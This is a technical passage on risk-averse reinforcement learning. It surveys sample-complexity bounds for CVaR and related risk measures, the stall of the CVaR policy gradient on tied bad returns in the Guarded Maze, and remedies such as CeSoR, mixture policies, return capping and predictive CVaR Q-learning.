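where V̂(b) is the agent's optimistic estimate of the expected shortfall. It follows that V̂(b) is at most αb, and therefore at most α. The true expected shortfall exceeds α by no more than the estimation error. A quantity between 0 and 1 never has a variance above its mean, so the variance of the shortfall is also at most α plus the estimation error. A lump of probability exactly at the budget does no harm, because an episode that just reaches the budget has no shortfall.

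This gives regret of order √(SAK/α) for any distribution of returns between 0 and 1, plus smaller terms that still contain 1/α. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the leading term implies that it takes about 80,000 episodes to bring the average regret per episode down to 0.1 with ten states, four actions and α = 0.05, compared with 4,000 for the mean. But the leading term dominates only when K exceeds roughly S²A²H⁴/α² (and a smaller second limit), which is 6.4 billion episodes with ten steps per episode. The theorem is therefore of little use for predicting how the algorithm performs at realistic sample sizes, and it covers only problems with a finite number of states, known reward distributions and unknown transitions. Its main value is in showing that lumpy returns don't make CVaR fundamentally harder to learn in the long run.

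### Learning from a simulator

A simulator makes exploration unnecessary, because the agent can draw a next state for any state and action it chooses. For static risk in this setting, Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, bound the number of draws needed for each combination of state, action and stage. Costs lie between 0 and 1 at each stage, T is the number of stages, and ε is the permitted error in the CVaR of the total cost. Up to logarithmic factors, the bounds are

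$$\frac{T^2}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}\ \text{to evaluate a given policy,}\qquad \frac{T^3}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}\ \text{to find a near-optimal one}$$

With T = 10, α = 0.05 and ε = 1, finding a policy takes about 400,000 draws per combination, compared with 1,000 for the mean. The evaluation bound covers policies whose action probabilities change smoothly with the accumulated cost. An optimal policy can switch actions abruptly when that cost crosses some value, so Chávez and Li's proof replaces it with a slightly randomised policy that is nearly as good.

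The 1/α² factor in these bounds is probably an artefact of the proof. Dividing a shortfall by α can produce values up to T/α, and a bound based on this range contains 1/α². A bound based on the variance can use the fact that the shortfall is rarely positive, which removes one factor of 1/α. For a single stage, plain Monte Carlo estimation already achieves 1/α.

For nested CVaR in discounted problems with a simulator, Mortensen and Talebi argue that the number of draws must grow like 1/α². The best upper bound they cite is of order SA/(α²ε²(1−γ)⁴) draws in total, and they present a lower bound of order SA/(α²ε²(1−γ)²). The best earlier lower bound grew only like 1/α, which is a factor of 100 at α = 0.01, compared with 10,000 for 1/α².

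However, their lower bound is hard to reconcile with the variance argument. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the true values of the next states lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The error in estimating the CVaR of these values from n draws is of order 1/((1−γ)√(αn)). Discounting limits the accumulated error over all later steps to 1/(1−γ) times the error of a single step. About 1/(αε²(1−γ)⁴) draws per state and action should therefore be enough to estimate the optimal values when ε is small. This is less than the stated minimum once α is well below (1−γ)². Unless this argument is flawed, nested CVaR does not need a number of draws proportional to 1/α², and the earlier lower bound with 1/α is the safer guide.

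### Measures with exponential cost or no guarantee

Mortensen and Talebi prove that no fixed number of samples is enough to learn the worst-case measure. Their example has a single action that leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one. The worst case is the good state if p = 1 and the bad state if p is even slightly lower. With p = 0.999999, there is a 99.9 percent chance that a thousand draws all lead to the good state, which leaves the agent unable to tell whether p is 1. For any fixed number of draws, there is a p below 1 but so close to it that the agent will probably see only the good state. CVaR at α = 0.05 doesn't have this problem, because a one-in-a-million failure lowers it by only 0.00002 of the difference in value between the two states.

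The same proof covers every optimized certainty equivalent whose utility is minus infinity for some finite shortfall, and it applies to both static and nested risk. For example, a designer might treat losses up to some limit normally and any larger loss as infinitely bad. This is a reasonable way to state an absolute prohibition, but no algorithm can be guaranteed to learn such an objective from a fixed number of samples. Apart from the mean, the learnable members of the family are exactly those whose utility is finite everywhere.

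The entropic measure is learnable, but at a cost that can be exponential in the length of an episode. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, studied episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. They proved that for sufficiently large H and K, every algorithm has regret of at least the order of

$$\frac{e^{\beta H/2}-1}{\beta}\sqrt{KH\log(KH)}$$

on some problem. The entropic score always lies between 0 and H, like the return itself, so the exponential factor is not an effect of the units.

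The difficulty comes from the weight on rare failures. Let β = 0.5 and H = 20, and suppose a policy earns nothing with probability e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000, and 20 otherwise. The possibility of failure lowers the mean by 0.0009 but the entropic score by 1.4. An agent that has run a few thousand episodes will probably never have seen the failure. The factor in front of the square root is 29 times its risk-neutral limit at H = 20 and about 2,200 times that limit at H = 40.

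The factor depends on β multiplied by the largest possible return. If a designer reduces β as episodes get longer so that βH stays at 1, the factor is only 1.3 times its risk-neutral value. It grows exponentially with episode length when β, the agent's risk aversion per unit of reward, stays fixed.

The upper and lower bounds of Fei and colleagues are far apart. At β = 0.5 and H = 20, the exponent is 5 in the lower bound and 600 in the upper bound, where it grows with H². Later work has narrowed the gap. For discounted problems with a simulator, Mortensen and Talebi cite an upper bound whose exponent is proportional to β/(1−γ), which corresponds to βH, and a lower bound that is also exponential in 1/(1−γ).

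EVaR has a similar problem. Chávez and Li's bound for it grows exponentially with T·ln(1/α)/ε, and they note that the exponential dependence on the accuracy is unavoidable in general, even for a single stage. If a policy returns 1 except for a one-in-a-million chance of 0, its EVaR at α = 0.05 is about 0.74. If the chance is one in a billion, the EVaR is still only about 0.83. EVaR protects against a wide range of model errors because its adversary can multiply tiny probabilities by huge factors, but this is also why it takes many episodes to estimate.

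### Why sampled nested risk is biased

Nested risk is also difficult to estimate because the agent needs the risk of what follows from every state, but an ordinary episode shows only one next state per visit. The CVaR of a single observation is the observation itself, so averaging these estimates over many visits gives the mean, and an agent that used it would be risk-neutral whatever α its designer chose.

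Drawing several next states from the same state helps, but small samples then bias the estimate upward at every step. In the example of 100 fair coin flips, the nested CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0. With two draws per flip, the estimate for each flip is the lower of the two results, which is 1 with probability 0.25, so the estimates for 100 flips add up to 25 on average.

| Draws per flip | Average estimate of the nested CVaR |
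|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 10 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 4.0 |
| True value | 0 |

The bias here falls slowly, roughly as one over the square root of the number of draws, and repeating the whole procedure does not reduce it.

CVaR offers a way out that most risk measures lack. Ruszczyński and Zhang treat the threshold η as part of the agent's action. In terms of returns, a single observed next state Y then gives the estimate

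$$r+\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\big(\eta-V(Y)\big)_+$$

This is unbiased for a fixed η and known values V. The agent learns a separate value for each η and chooses the best η along with the best action. The method also works for weighted averages of the mean and several CVaRs. It doesn't work for the mean minus a multiple of the shortfall below the mean, because the agent must know the mean before it can compute the shortfall.

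### Making the small sample part of the objective

Ruszczyński and Yang (2023), in *Risk-Averse Control of Markov Systems with Value Function Learning*, solve the problem by changing the objective. They start from any risk measure σ for a single step, fix a small batch size N, and define a new measure as the average result of applying σ to N random draws:

$$\sigma^{(N)}(X)=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(X_1,\dots,X_N)\big]$$

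By definition, one batch gives an unbiased estimate of the mini-batch risk measure. Ruszczyński and Yang prove that this measure is coherent whenever the underlying risk measure σ is. The batch size N stays fixed, often at a very small number, because the aim is no longer to approximate σ.

The simplest example uses the worst case for σ, so the score is the expected lowest value among N draws. For the coin flips with N = 2, the nested score is 25, which is the exact value of the mini-batch measure, although it is a badly biased estimate of the nested CVaR. On the short route, treated as a single step, the score is −6.4 with N = 1, −12.2 with N = 2 and −63.7 with N = 20. An agent with N = 2 already prefers the detour, which scores −10.

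N acts much like 1/α, because the measure can multiply an outcome's probability by at most N. But the weight declines gradually from the worst outcome to the best instead of dropping to zero at the edge of the tail, so the agent keeps some incentive to improve its better outcomes. A designer who cares specifically about the worst 5 percent does not get that exact objective and has to choose a batch size to approximate it.

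The method also requires a simulator or some other way to draw several next states from the same state. A robot on a real road gets only one. In the learning algorithm of Ruszczyński and Zhang, the agent observes N possible next states at each step and continues the episode from one of them, chosen at random. They represent each state and action by d features instead of a table and prove regret of order

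$$d^{3/2}HN^{H-1}\sqrt{K}$$

for N of at least 2, up to logarithmic factors. With N = 2, the factor N^(H−1) is 128 for episodes of 8 steps but about 540 million for 30 steps.

The exponential growth arises because the nested measure can give a rare sequence of states far more weight than its probability. When N = 2, it can double the weight of a bad transition at every step, but the agent still encounters the sequence only at its natural frequency. An agent that can query a simulator at any state avoids this problem, which is why Mortensen and Talebi's bounds for nested CVaR grow only polynomially with the effective horizon 1/(1−γ).

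Less risk-averse objectives reduce the factor. If the score gives 90 percent weight to the mean and 10 percent to the lower of two draws, the weight of a transition grows by a factor of at most 1.1 per step, and over 30 steps the total factor is about 16 instead of 540 million. Ruszczyński and Zhang note that exponential growth can't be eliminated for every risk measure, as the lower bound for the entropic measure shows.

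### Noise in step-by-step learning

Temporal-difference methods, such as Q-learning, move an estimate part of the way towards a new target after every step. For nested CVaR, the target can be the unbiased estimate with a threshold, but this estimate is extremely noisy when outcomes vary widely.

If we again treat the short route as one step, with η at its correct value of −44.4 and α = 0.05, the target is −44.4 in 95 percent of trips. In the other 5 percent, it averages −684 because the agent multiplies the shortfall by 20. These targets average to the correct −76.4, but their standard deviation is 200, against 19.2 for a risk-neutral agent. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the target, the estimate keeps fluctuating around −76.4 with a standard deviation of about 46, compared with 4.4 for the risk-neutral agent. Smaller updates reduce the fluctuation, but the agent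 then needs many more trips to learn.

Approximating the values with features adds a problem of stability. Ruszczyński and Yang's guarantee that repeated evaluation of a policy converges requires

$$\gamma\sqrt{1+\kappa}<1$$

where κ is the largest proportional change that the risk measure's adversary can make to a transition probability. The approximation is most accurate in the states that the policy visits often, while the adversary shifts weight to states that it visits rarely. For CVaR at α of at most 0.5, the condition can require γ to be below √α, which is 0.22 at α = 0.05. Most tasks need a discount factor much closer to 1. The method may still converge when the condition fails, but without this guarantee. For the mean minus 0.1 times the average shortfall below it, any γ up to 0.95 is enough.

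## Why training on the worst episodes can stall

The most direct way to train a risk-averse policy is to collect a batch of episodes and adjust the policy using only the worst fraction α of them. This method, the CVaR policy gradient, needs many episodes because it has to estimate a tail. A worse problem, which more data can't fix, is that the update is exactly zero if too many episodes end with the same bad return. The agent then stops learning, even if some of its episodes go well.

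### The CVaR policy gradient

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a formula for how the CVaR changes with the policy parameters θ. For a batch of N episodes, the estimate is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[R_i\le\hat q]\,(R_i-\hat q)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Here q̂ is the estimated VaR, the return at position αN when the batch is sorted from worst to best. The indicator 1[R_i ≤ q̂] equals 1 for episodes up to that position and 0 for the rest. With 400 episodes and α = 0.05, the agent therefore learns from only 20, and the factor 1/(αN) averages over them. The last sum is the same as in the risk-neutral update and gives the direction that makes the actions of episode i more likely.

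The factor R_i − q̂ determines how far episode i moves the policy. It is never positive, so the 20 episodes can only make their own actions less likely. The worst episode has the largest weight, and the 20th has no effect because its return is exactly q̂. Actions from better episodes gain probability only indirectly, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

In the risk-neutral update, the reference level b can be any constant, and a good choice only reduces noise. In the CVaR update, b has to be the VaR, because changing the policy also changes which episodes make up the worst fraction. Suppose action A gives a return spread evenly between 1 and 3, action B gives about 10, and the policy picks each half the time. At α = 0.05, the tail consists of A's returns between 1 and 1.2, which average 1.1. If the policy picked A only 40 percent of the time, the tail would reach up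 to 1.25 and its average would rise to 1.125, so the correct update makes A less likely. Setting b to the VaR of 1.2 does this, because the weights then average −0.1. If b were 0, all the weights would be positive and the update would make A more likely.

This requirement rules out a common way of reducing noise, which is to replace b with a critic, a learned estimate of the expected return from each state. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) explain in *Train Hard, Fight Easy* that a critic biases the CVaR gradient, so designers must choose between a noisy update and a biased one. They prove that the bias disappears when an agent trains on many tasks and the objective is the average return over the worst fraction of tasks. The policy can't change how often each task occurs, so any reference level works.

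### Blindness to success

Greenberg and colleagues showed that tied returns are a serious problem in tasks where many failures have the same return. Tamar and colleagues had assumed that returns have a continuous distribution, so that ties never occur. For discrete rewards, they suggested adding an arbitrarily small amount of noise to the return, and they considered the issue unimportant in practice. They saw no problem when they trained an agent to play Tetris with discrete scores, but a game of Tetris can end with many different scores, and the agent started from a policy that ordinary training had already improved.

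They say that a policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst fraction β of its episodes all have the same return. In terms of quantiles,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_u(R)=\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(R)\quad\text{for all }0<u\le\beta$$

Suppose β is larger than α. In a typical batch, more than αN episodes share the bad return, so q̂ equals that return. Episodes that did better have an indicator of 0, episodes with the bad return have R_i − q̂ = 0, and no episode did worse, so every term in the sum is zero. The policy stays the same, the next batch comes from the same distribution, and the update is zero again. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success, because good episodes never enter the calculation. Adding a little noise would make the returns continuous, but the weights R_i − q̂ within the barrier would be no larger than the noise.

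The agent escapes only if a batch happens to contain fewer than αN of the bad episodes. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sampled fraction can stray from its true probability, bounds the chance of this in a single batch by exp(−2N(β − α)²). Over n updates, the bound becomes

$$P(\text{escape})\le n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

Greenberg and colleagues give an example with N = 400, α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and a million updates. A batch then contains 100 bad episodes on average, and escape requires a batch with fewer than 20. The exponent is 2 × 400 × 0.2² = 32, and e⁻³² is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Over a million updates, this becomes 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, which is below the 10⁻⁷ they report. A barrier only slightly wider than α is much easier to escape. At β = 0.06, about one batch in six contains fewer than 20 bad episodes.

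Larger batches make escape less likely. With 4,000 episodes per batch, the exponent in the example rises from 32 to 320. The true gradient is zero, because a slight change of policy still leaves more than 5 percent of episodes with the same bad return. Adding more data therefore only brings the estimated gradient closer to zero.

### The stall in the Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the stall in the Guarded Maze, the full version of their maze with the guard. The agent starts at a random point in the lower-left quarter of an 8 × 8 maze and receives 16 points for reaching the target. It loses one point per step, up to a total of 32, and the episode lasts at most 160 steps. An agent that wanders until the end without reaching the target or being fined therefore has a return of exactly −32.

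At the start of training, about 70 percent of episodes reached the target by the short route past the guard and about 10 percent by the long one. With the CVaR policy gradient at α = 0.05, the agent correctly learned to avoid the short route. The share of episodes on the long route rose to as much as half around the 15th update, but none was ever among the worst 5 percent. After about ten updates, the worst 20 episodes in most batches all had a return of −32, so the gradient was zero.

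The policy still drifted after that because the optimiser, Adam, has momentum, which keeps it moving for a while in the direction of earlier updates. Those updates had led the agent into the barrier, so the momentum didn't help it get out. By the 30th update, about 90 percent of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard. In testing, the final policy's mean and CVaR were both −32.

This policy did better on its own objective, CVaR, than the risk-neutral policy, which took the short route and had a CVaR of −63. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, trace this ranking to the limit on step costs, which keeps the total penalty for wandering small compared with a large fine. They removed the limit and trained the CVaR policy gradient six times, but no run learned to reach the target. Without the limit, failed episodes have far lower returns, but those that run to the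 end without a fine still have identical returns, so the barrier remains. Mead and colleagues also trained PPO, a policy gradient algorithm that uses a critic, on the worst episodes selected in the same way. Two of six runs found the long route, one took the short route and three never learned to reach the target.

A more extreme barrier is possible in another of their tests, a version of Bäuerle and Ott's casino game with 16 tokens and six bets. An agent that never bets gets a return of 0 in every episode, which is a tail barrier with β = 1. At α = 0.2, moderate bets have a better CVaR than not betting, but the CVaR policy gradient converged to an overly cautious policy with a CVaR close to zero.

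Not every task has this problem. In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) again found that the CVaR policy gradient failed in a maze, in an experiment with ten training runs. This was an especially hard test, because they used only 20 episodes per update at α = 0.1, so each update depended on the two worst episodes. With equally small batches at α = 0.2, the same method made progress on landing a simulated spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, though more slowly than the competing methods. Failures in those tasks differ from one another, so even the worst episodes contain information about what to improve. For example, a pendulum that stays up a little longer earns a little more.

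### Why a risk-neutral start is not enough

Since the barrier forms early in training, one remedy is to optimize the mean return first and train on the worst episodes later. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, did this with simulated robots whose mass, friction and other properties varied between episodes. Learning was unstable when they used only the worst episodes from the start, so they first trained on all episodes for a few iterations. Their hopping robot then learned to move reliably across a wide range of body masses.

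Starting with risk-neutral training works if the resulting policy is a good starting point for the risk-averse one. A robust way of hopping is probably a modified version of an ordinary one, but the long route through the maze starts in a different direction from the short route. Greenberg and colleagues report that a risk-neutral warm start only encouraged the short route. An agent that then switches to CVaR can learn to avoid the guard, but it no longer tries the long route, so it can't learn that the long route is better.

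### Sampling bad conditions

An episode can have a low return because the conditions were bad or because the agent acted badly, and the CVaR policy gradient does not distinguish between the two. In the maze, the agent must learn which route is better under bad conditions, but the episodes it trains on contain mostly fines and aimless wandering. Greenberg and colleagues therefore combine two mechanisms in a method called CeSoR, for "cross-entropy soft risk". A soft-risk schedule starts with α near 1 and lowers it gradually, so that the agent also learns from its successes. Meanwhile, a sampler makes dangerous conditions more common in training.

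The sampler requires the trainer to control some of the environment's randomness, which they call the context C. In the maze, the context is whether a guard is present and how large the fine is. The agent doesn't observe it. The sampler draws contexts from a distribution D_φ, whose parameters φ are the probability of a guard and the mean fine. They start at the true values, φ₀ = (0.2, 32). Each update then has four steps:

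1. The trainer draws 80 contexts from the original distribution and 320 from the sampler's current one, and runs one episode in each.
2. Each of the 320 episodes receives an importance weight w = D_φ₀(C)/D_φ(C), which corrects for how much more or less often the sampler draws its context. The other 80 have a weight of 1.
3. The sampler selects the episodes with the lowest returns and moves φ to the weighted average of their contexts.
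4. The policy takes a CVaR policy gradient step with the importance weights and a softened risk level α′.

For example, if the sampler raises the probability of a guard from 0.2 to 0.5, an episode with a guard has a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and one without a guard has a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Half of the sampled episodes contain a guard, but their share of the total weight is still 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

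Step 3 is a version of the cross-entropy method, a general technique for sampling rare events. It adjusts φ to bring the sampled episodes as close as possible, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the worst fraction α of ordinary episodes. At first there may be too few such episodes to fit φ reliably, so the sampler uses the worst 20 percent of its own episodes until enough of them fall below the 5 percent quantile of the ordinary ones. The 80 ordinary contexts cover the full range of conditions, because which conditions are dangerous can change as the agent learns. Once the agent had learned the long route, fines no longer affected its returns, and the sampler moved back towards the original distribution.

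The risk level in step 4 follows the schedule

$$\alpha'_m=\max\Big(\alpha,\;1-(1-\alpha)\frac{m}{0.8\,M}\Big)$$

where m is the number of the current update and M the total. With M = 250, the level falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.05 over the first 200 updates and stays there for the last 50. A barrier stops learning only if it is wider than α′, which is almost impossible when α′ is close to 1.

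### How much a perfect sampler would save

If the sampler could draw episodes directly from the worst fraction α, every episode in the batch would contribute to the update. To see how much this reduces the variance, write the contribution of one ordinary episode as

$$H=\frac1\alpha\,\mathbf 1[R\le q]\,(R-q)\,\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where q is the true VaR, and let g = E[H] be the true gradient. With ordinary sampling, the variance of one contribution is E[H²] − g². (With several parameters, this holds for each of them separately.)

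A perfect sampler makes every episode in the tail 1/α times as likely and never draws any other. The importance weight is therefore α for every episode, and the contribution becomes αH. Its mean is still g, because the factors 1/α and α cancel. Its mean square contains α² from the weight and 1/α from the sampling, which leaves αE[H²]. The variance is then

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E[H^2]-g^2\;\le\;\alpha\big(\mathbb E[H^2]-g^2\big)$$

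The inequality holds because αg² is at most g². At α = 0.05 the variance is at most a twentieth of what it was, so 400 episodes from a perfect sampler give an estimate at least as precise as 8,000 ordinary ones.

Real samplers don't fully achieve this. An exponential distribution with a higher mean still produces many small fines, and the return also depends on the agent's own actions and the noise in its movements. Imperfect importance sampling can still help a great deal. In Tamar and colleagues' Tetris experiments, a different form of importance sampling made training more than twice as fast at α = 0.01 with 200 episodes per batch.

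### Why both parts are needed

Greenberg and colleagues also trained agents with only one of the two mechanisms. With the sampler alone, the agent encountered more guards but was as blind to success as with the plain CVaR policy gradient, because it still learned only from its worst episodes. With the schedule alone, the agent did learn from episodes on the long route, but it came to prefer the short one. If the detour always lowers the return by 10, the long route has the higher CVaR only when α is below 0.64, which the schedule reaches around the 76th update. By then, the agent had stopped taking the long route. With both mechanisms, the agent learned the long route. Its mean return was 2 and its CVaR was −7, compared with 4 and −63 for the risk-neutral agent. Each mechanism alone also did worse than the combination in driving and server-allocation tasks.

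Greenberg and colleagues explain that the sampler keeps the agent risk-averse while the schedule is still close to risk-neutral, but this can't be the whole explanation. If the importance weights are exact, the average update at α′ = 1 is the risk-neutral one, whatever contexts the sampler draws. In that case, sampling guards more often makes the update less noisy but doesn't change which route it reinforces on average.

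The weights were not exact because the researchers clipped them to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. If the sampler raises the probability of a guard to 0.9, episodes without a guard should have a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8, but they receive only 5. Episodes with a guard then make up 29 percent of the total weight instead of 20. Very large fines, whose weights should be far below 1/5, also count too much. Clipping therefore makes the maze look more dangerous than it is, and this bias may partly explain why the combination works.

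### Limits of the remedy

The most important limitation is that the trainer must control the conditions. This is easy in a simulator. On real roads, a company can choose to collect more data at dangerous hours, but it can't decide when another driver will brake. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, consider the requirement unrealistic for many reinforcement learning tasks, and Luo and Delage left CeSoR out of their comparison because of it. Several newer methods, including theirs, work without such control.

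The designer also has to choose which conditions the sampler may vary and what family of distributions it draws from. Dangers outside that family get no extra training episodes. The schedule is a heuristic, and the paper that introduced it leaves open how to adapt it to the task. Mead and colleagues warn that lowering α gradually can leave the policy stuck at the risk-neutral optimum when the risk-averse one is very different, as happened in the maze without the sampler. The proof that CeSoR converges to a local optimum assumes continuous returns, so it doesn't cover the flat tails that motivated the method.

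The evidence for the stall is stronger than the evidence that CeSoR fixes it. Other researchers have reproduced the failure of the CVaR policy gradient over several training runs and in modified mazes. The error bars that Greenberg and colleagues report for CeSoR reflect variation between episodes, not between training runs, and the later maze comparisons didn't include CeSoR. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues found some further support when they used the same kind of sampler to choose training tasks, a more natural use because a trainer often decides which tasks an agent practises. On simulated robots, training only on the worst tasks in each batch failed completely, while the version that oversampled hard tasks improved returns on them.

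## Methods that learn from all episodes

The CVaR policy gradient learns only from the worst episodes. This makes its evaluation of a policy noisy, and ignoring successful episodes ("blindness to success") makes its exploration poor. CeSoR addresses both problems but requires control over the training conditions. Several other methods do not need that control and use information from the episodes that the CVaR policy gradient discards.

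### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

A cautious driver on an empty road drives much like anyone else. Luo and colleagues start from the observation that many tasks call for caution in only some states, and build a policy from two parts:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=w(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s)+(1-w(s))\,\pi^n(a\mid s)$$

Here πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and w(s) is the probability that the agent follows π′ in state s. The CVaR policy gradient still trains w and π′ on the worst episodes. The agent also stores every episode, and an offline algorithm, which learns from recorded data, regularly uses them all to improve πⁿ. Because πⁿ often reaches the goal, fewer episodes share the same bad return and the gradient is less likely to vanish.

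In a small maze, the agent lost 1 point per step and gained 10 at the goal, and one cell on the shortest path gave a random reward with mean −1 and standard deviation 30. At α = 0.1, the noise from one visit to that cell lowers the CVaR by about 53 if nothing else varies, so a slightly longer path around it is much better. Over ten training runs, the mixture learned the longer path, while the CVaR policy gradient learned nothing useful. The researchers made the test easier by supplying the best risk-neutral policy in advance. That policy agreed with the cautious one almost everywhere, so the agent only had to change its behaviour near the start.

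In two tests with simulated walking robots, the agent had to learn the risk-neutral part as well. The robots earned reward for moving away from the origin in either direction, but the rewards in one direction were very noisy. At α = 0.2, robots trained with the mixture learned to walk in the less noisy direction. Robots trained with the CVaR policy gradient stayed near the origin.

The risk-neutral component of the mixture has to keep learning during training. When Luo and colleagues trained a risk-neutral network for 3,000 episodes on a spacecraft-landing task and then froze it, the mixture learned a suboptimal policy. They suggest that the frozen network had been trained mostly on states along the risk-neutral route and performed poorly elsewhere. They did not test tasks that require caution in most states, where a risk-neutral component is less useful.

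### Capping returns and paying them out in steps

For a fixed threshold η, maximising CVaR means minimising the average shortfall of the return R below η. Since −(η − R)₊ equals min(R, η) − η, this is the same as maximising the average of min(R, η). Mead and colleagues therefore keep the good episodes and cap their returns at η. The right cap is the VaR of the return under the best CVaR policy.

In the two-route example at α = 0.05, that policy takes the long route, so the cap is −10. The long route then scores −10 and the short route −14.7, because episodes without a guard count as −10 and the fines keep most of their effect. In the Guarded Maze, the agent trained with CeSoR had a CVaR of −7, so its VaR was at least −7. If that VaR is the cap, an episode whose return reaches the cap scores at least 25 points more than one in which the agent wanders and gets −32. The agent can therefore learn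 from successes that the CVaR policy gradient ignores.

The designer doesn't normally know the best policy's VaR before training, so the cap may be based on a wrong estimate. With a cap above about −4.4, the short route scores higher. With a cap of −44.4, the long route still scores higher, but only by 1.6 instead of 4.7, and the agent has no reason to shorten a trip whose return is already above −44.4.

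The capped return can also reach the agent in instalments. If k_t is the total reward up to and including step t, the agent receives

$$\hat r_t=\min(k_t,\eta)-\min(k_{t-1},\eta)$$

With a cap of 5 and rewards of 3, 4 and −1, the running totals are 3, 7 and 6, and the agent receives 3, 2 and 0. These add up to 5, the capped return.

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, arrive at the same payments from the budget method. Instead of a single penalty at the end for any unmet budget b, their agent receives a reward at every step for reducing the remaining shortfall:

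$$\tilde r=(b)_+-(b-r)_+$$

Without discounting, this equals the capped instalment, since b is the cap minus the total so far. Their version also covers discounting and tasks with no fixed end. In such tasks the final penalty never arrives, and the original equation's only bounded solution is zero everywhere, which gives no basis for choosing actions. With the new reward, repeated planning converges to the correct values from any bounded starting point.

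Their Q-learning algorithm also uses each observation many times. The reward and the next state don't depend on the budget, so after one transition the agent can update its estimates for every budget on a grid. One training run therefore works for all risk levels, and for each α the designer only has to search for the best starting budget.

Muni and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that loses 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater. With a grid of 5,000 budgets, Q-learning converged to nearly the same values as exact planning after 50,000 training iterations. The robot entered fewer craters as α fell. The ten runs differed most when α was between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route switches from a short corridor to a longer path.

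They used tables of values and have not yet tried neural networks. Their error bound is also loose. For budgets spaced Δ apart, it limits the error in CVaR to

$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}$$

With γ = 0.95, α = 0.05 and a spacing of 0.1, the grid has 38 points. In the experiments, the upper and lower estimates moved closer together as the grid became finer.

When values are stored in a table, the benefit of the step-by-step reward is a sensible starting point. The new value of a state is the old one plus (b)₊, which doesn't depend on the action. Apart from rounding, an agent that starts with a table of zeros and learns from the new reward makes the same decisions as one that uses the old formulation with starting values of −(b)₊. Those starting values amount to assuming that no more reward will come. Bounded values and frequent rewards may help more with neural networks, which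 can't easily be given such starting values.

### Predictive CVaR Q-learning

Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, also start from the budget method. They point out that the final penalty is zero in roughly a fraction 1 − α of episodes, and that a single number at the end doesn't show which action was responsible. Their agent learns two functions instead of one. Let G_t be the total reward from step t to the end of an episode of T steps, without discounting. For a state s, a remaining budget b and an action a, the functions are

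$$g_t(s,b,a)=P(G_t\le b),\qquad f_t(s,b,a)=\mathbb E\big[G_t\,\mathbf 1[G_t\le b]\big]$$

The tail probability g is the chance that the episode ends in the tail, meaning that the agent earns no more than its budget. The tail value f is the average of G_t with every episode outside the tail counted as zero, so f/g is the average of G_t within the tail. Together they give the quantity that the agent wants to maximise:

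$$-\mathbb E\big[(b-G_t)_+\big]=f_t(s,b,a)-b\,g_t(s,b,a)$$

On the short route with b = −44.4, the tail probability is 0.05 and the tail value is 0.05 × (−76.4) = −3.82. The right-hand side is then −3.82 + 2.22 = −1.6, the negative of the expected shortfall.

#### The recursion

After a reward r, the agent will finish within the old budget b exactly when its later rewards stay within the new budget b − r. The tail probability therefore passes unchanged from one step to the next:

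$$g_t(s,b,a)=\mathbb E\big[g_{t+1}(s',b-r,a')\big]$$

where a′ is the next action. The tail value has an extra term:

$$f_t(s,b,a)=\mathbb E\big[f_{t+1}(s',b-r,a')+r\,g_{t+1}(s',b-r,a')\big]$$

This term weights the reward r by the probability that the episode will end in the tail. After the last step, f is 0, and g is 1 if the remaining budget is at least zero and 0 otherwise.

Kim and Min thus turn one delayed signal into a signal at every step. Suppose the agent takes a detour with a reward of −4 and then has a 10 percent chance of ending in the tail. The detour immediately contributes −0.4 to the tail value. In the original budget method, the same step has a reward of 0, and the −4 appears only in the final penalty.

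Training works much like ordinary Q-learning. The agent usually takes the action with the highest f − b·g and sometimes a random one. It stores each transition with the rewards collected before it, then moves f and g towards the right-hand sides of the two recursions. As in Muni and colleagues' algorithm, each stored transition serves a whole grid of budgets. Every 500 episodes, the agent also picks a new starting budget η, the one that maximises

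$$f_1(s_1,\eta,a)+\eta\,\big(\alpha-g_1(s_1,\eta,a)\big)$$

with the best action a. This expression is α times the threshold formula for CVaR. Kim and Min prove that if f and g are accurate, switching to the actions with the highest f − b·g never lowers the CVaR that the agent can reach with its best starting budget.

Their proofs assume that no single return has positive probability, which rules out the flat tails that cause blindness to success. The recursions may not need this assumption, because an episode that exactly meets its budget has no shortfall.

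#### Does the split reduce noise?

Kim and Min argue that the split makes learning more stable. The agent can estimate a probability by counting, whereas the average size of a rare shortfall is much noisier. But g still depends on information that arrives only at the end of the episode. For a table of values, the split need not change anything. Subtracting b times the target for g from the target for f gives

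$$f_{t+1}+r\,g_{t+1}-b\,g_{t+1}=f_{t+1}-(b-r)\,g_{t+1}$$

The right-hand side is minus the expected shortfall at the next step, which is the same target the original budget method uses. The two methods therefore make the same decisions when they have equal step sizes and matching starting values.
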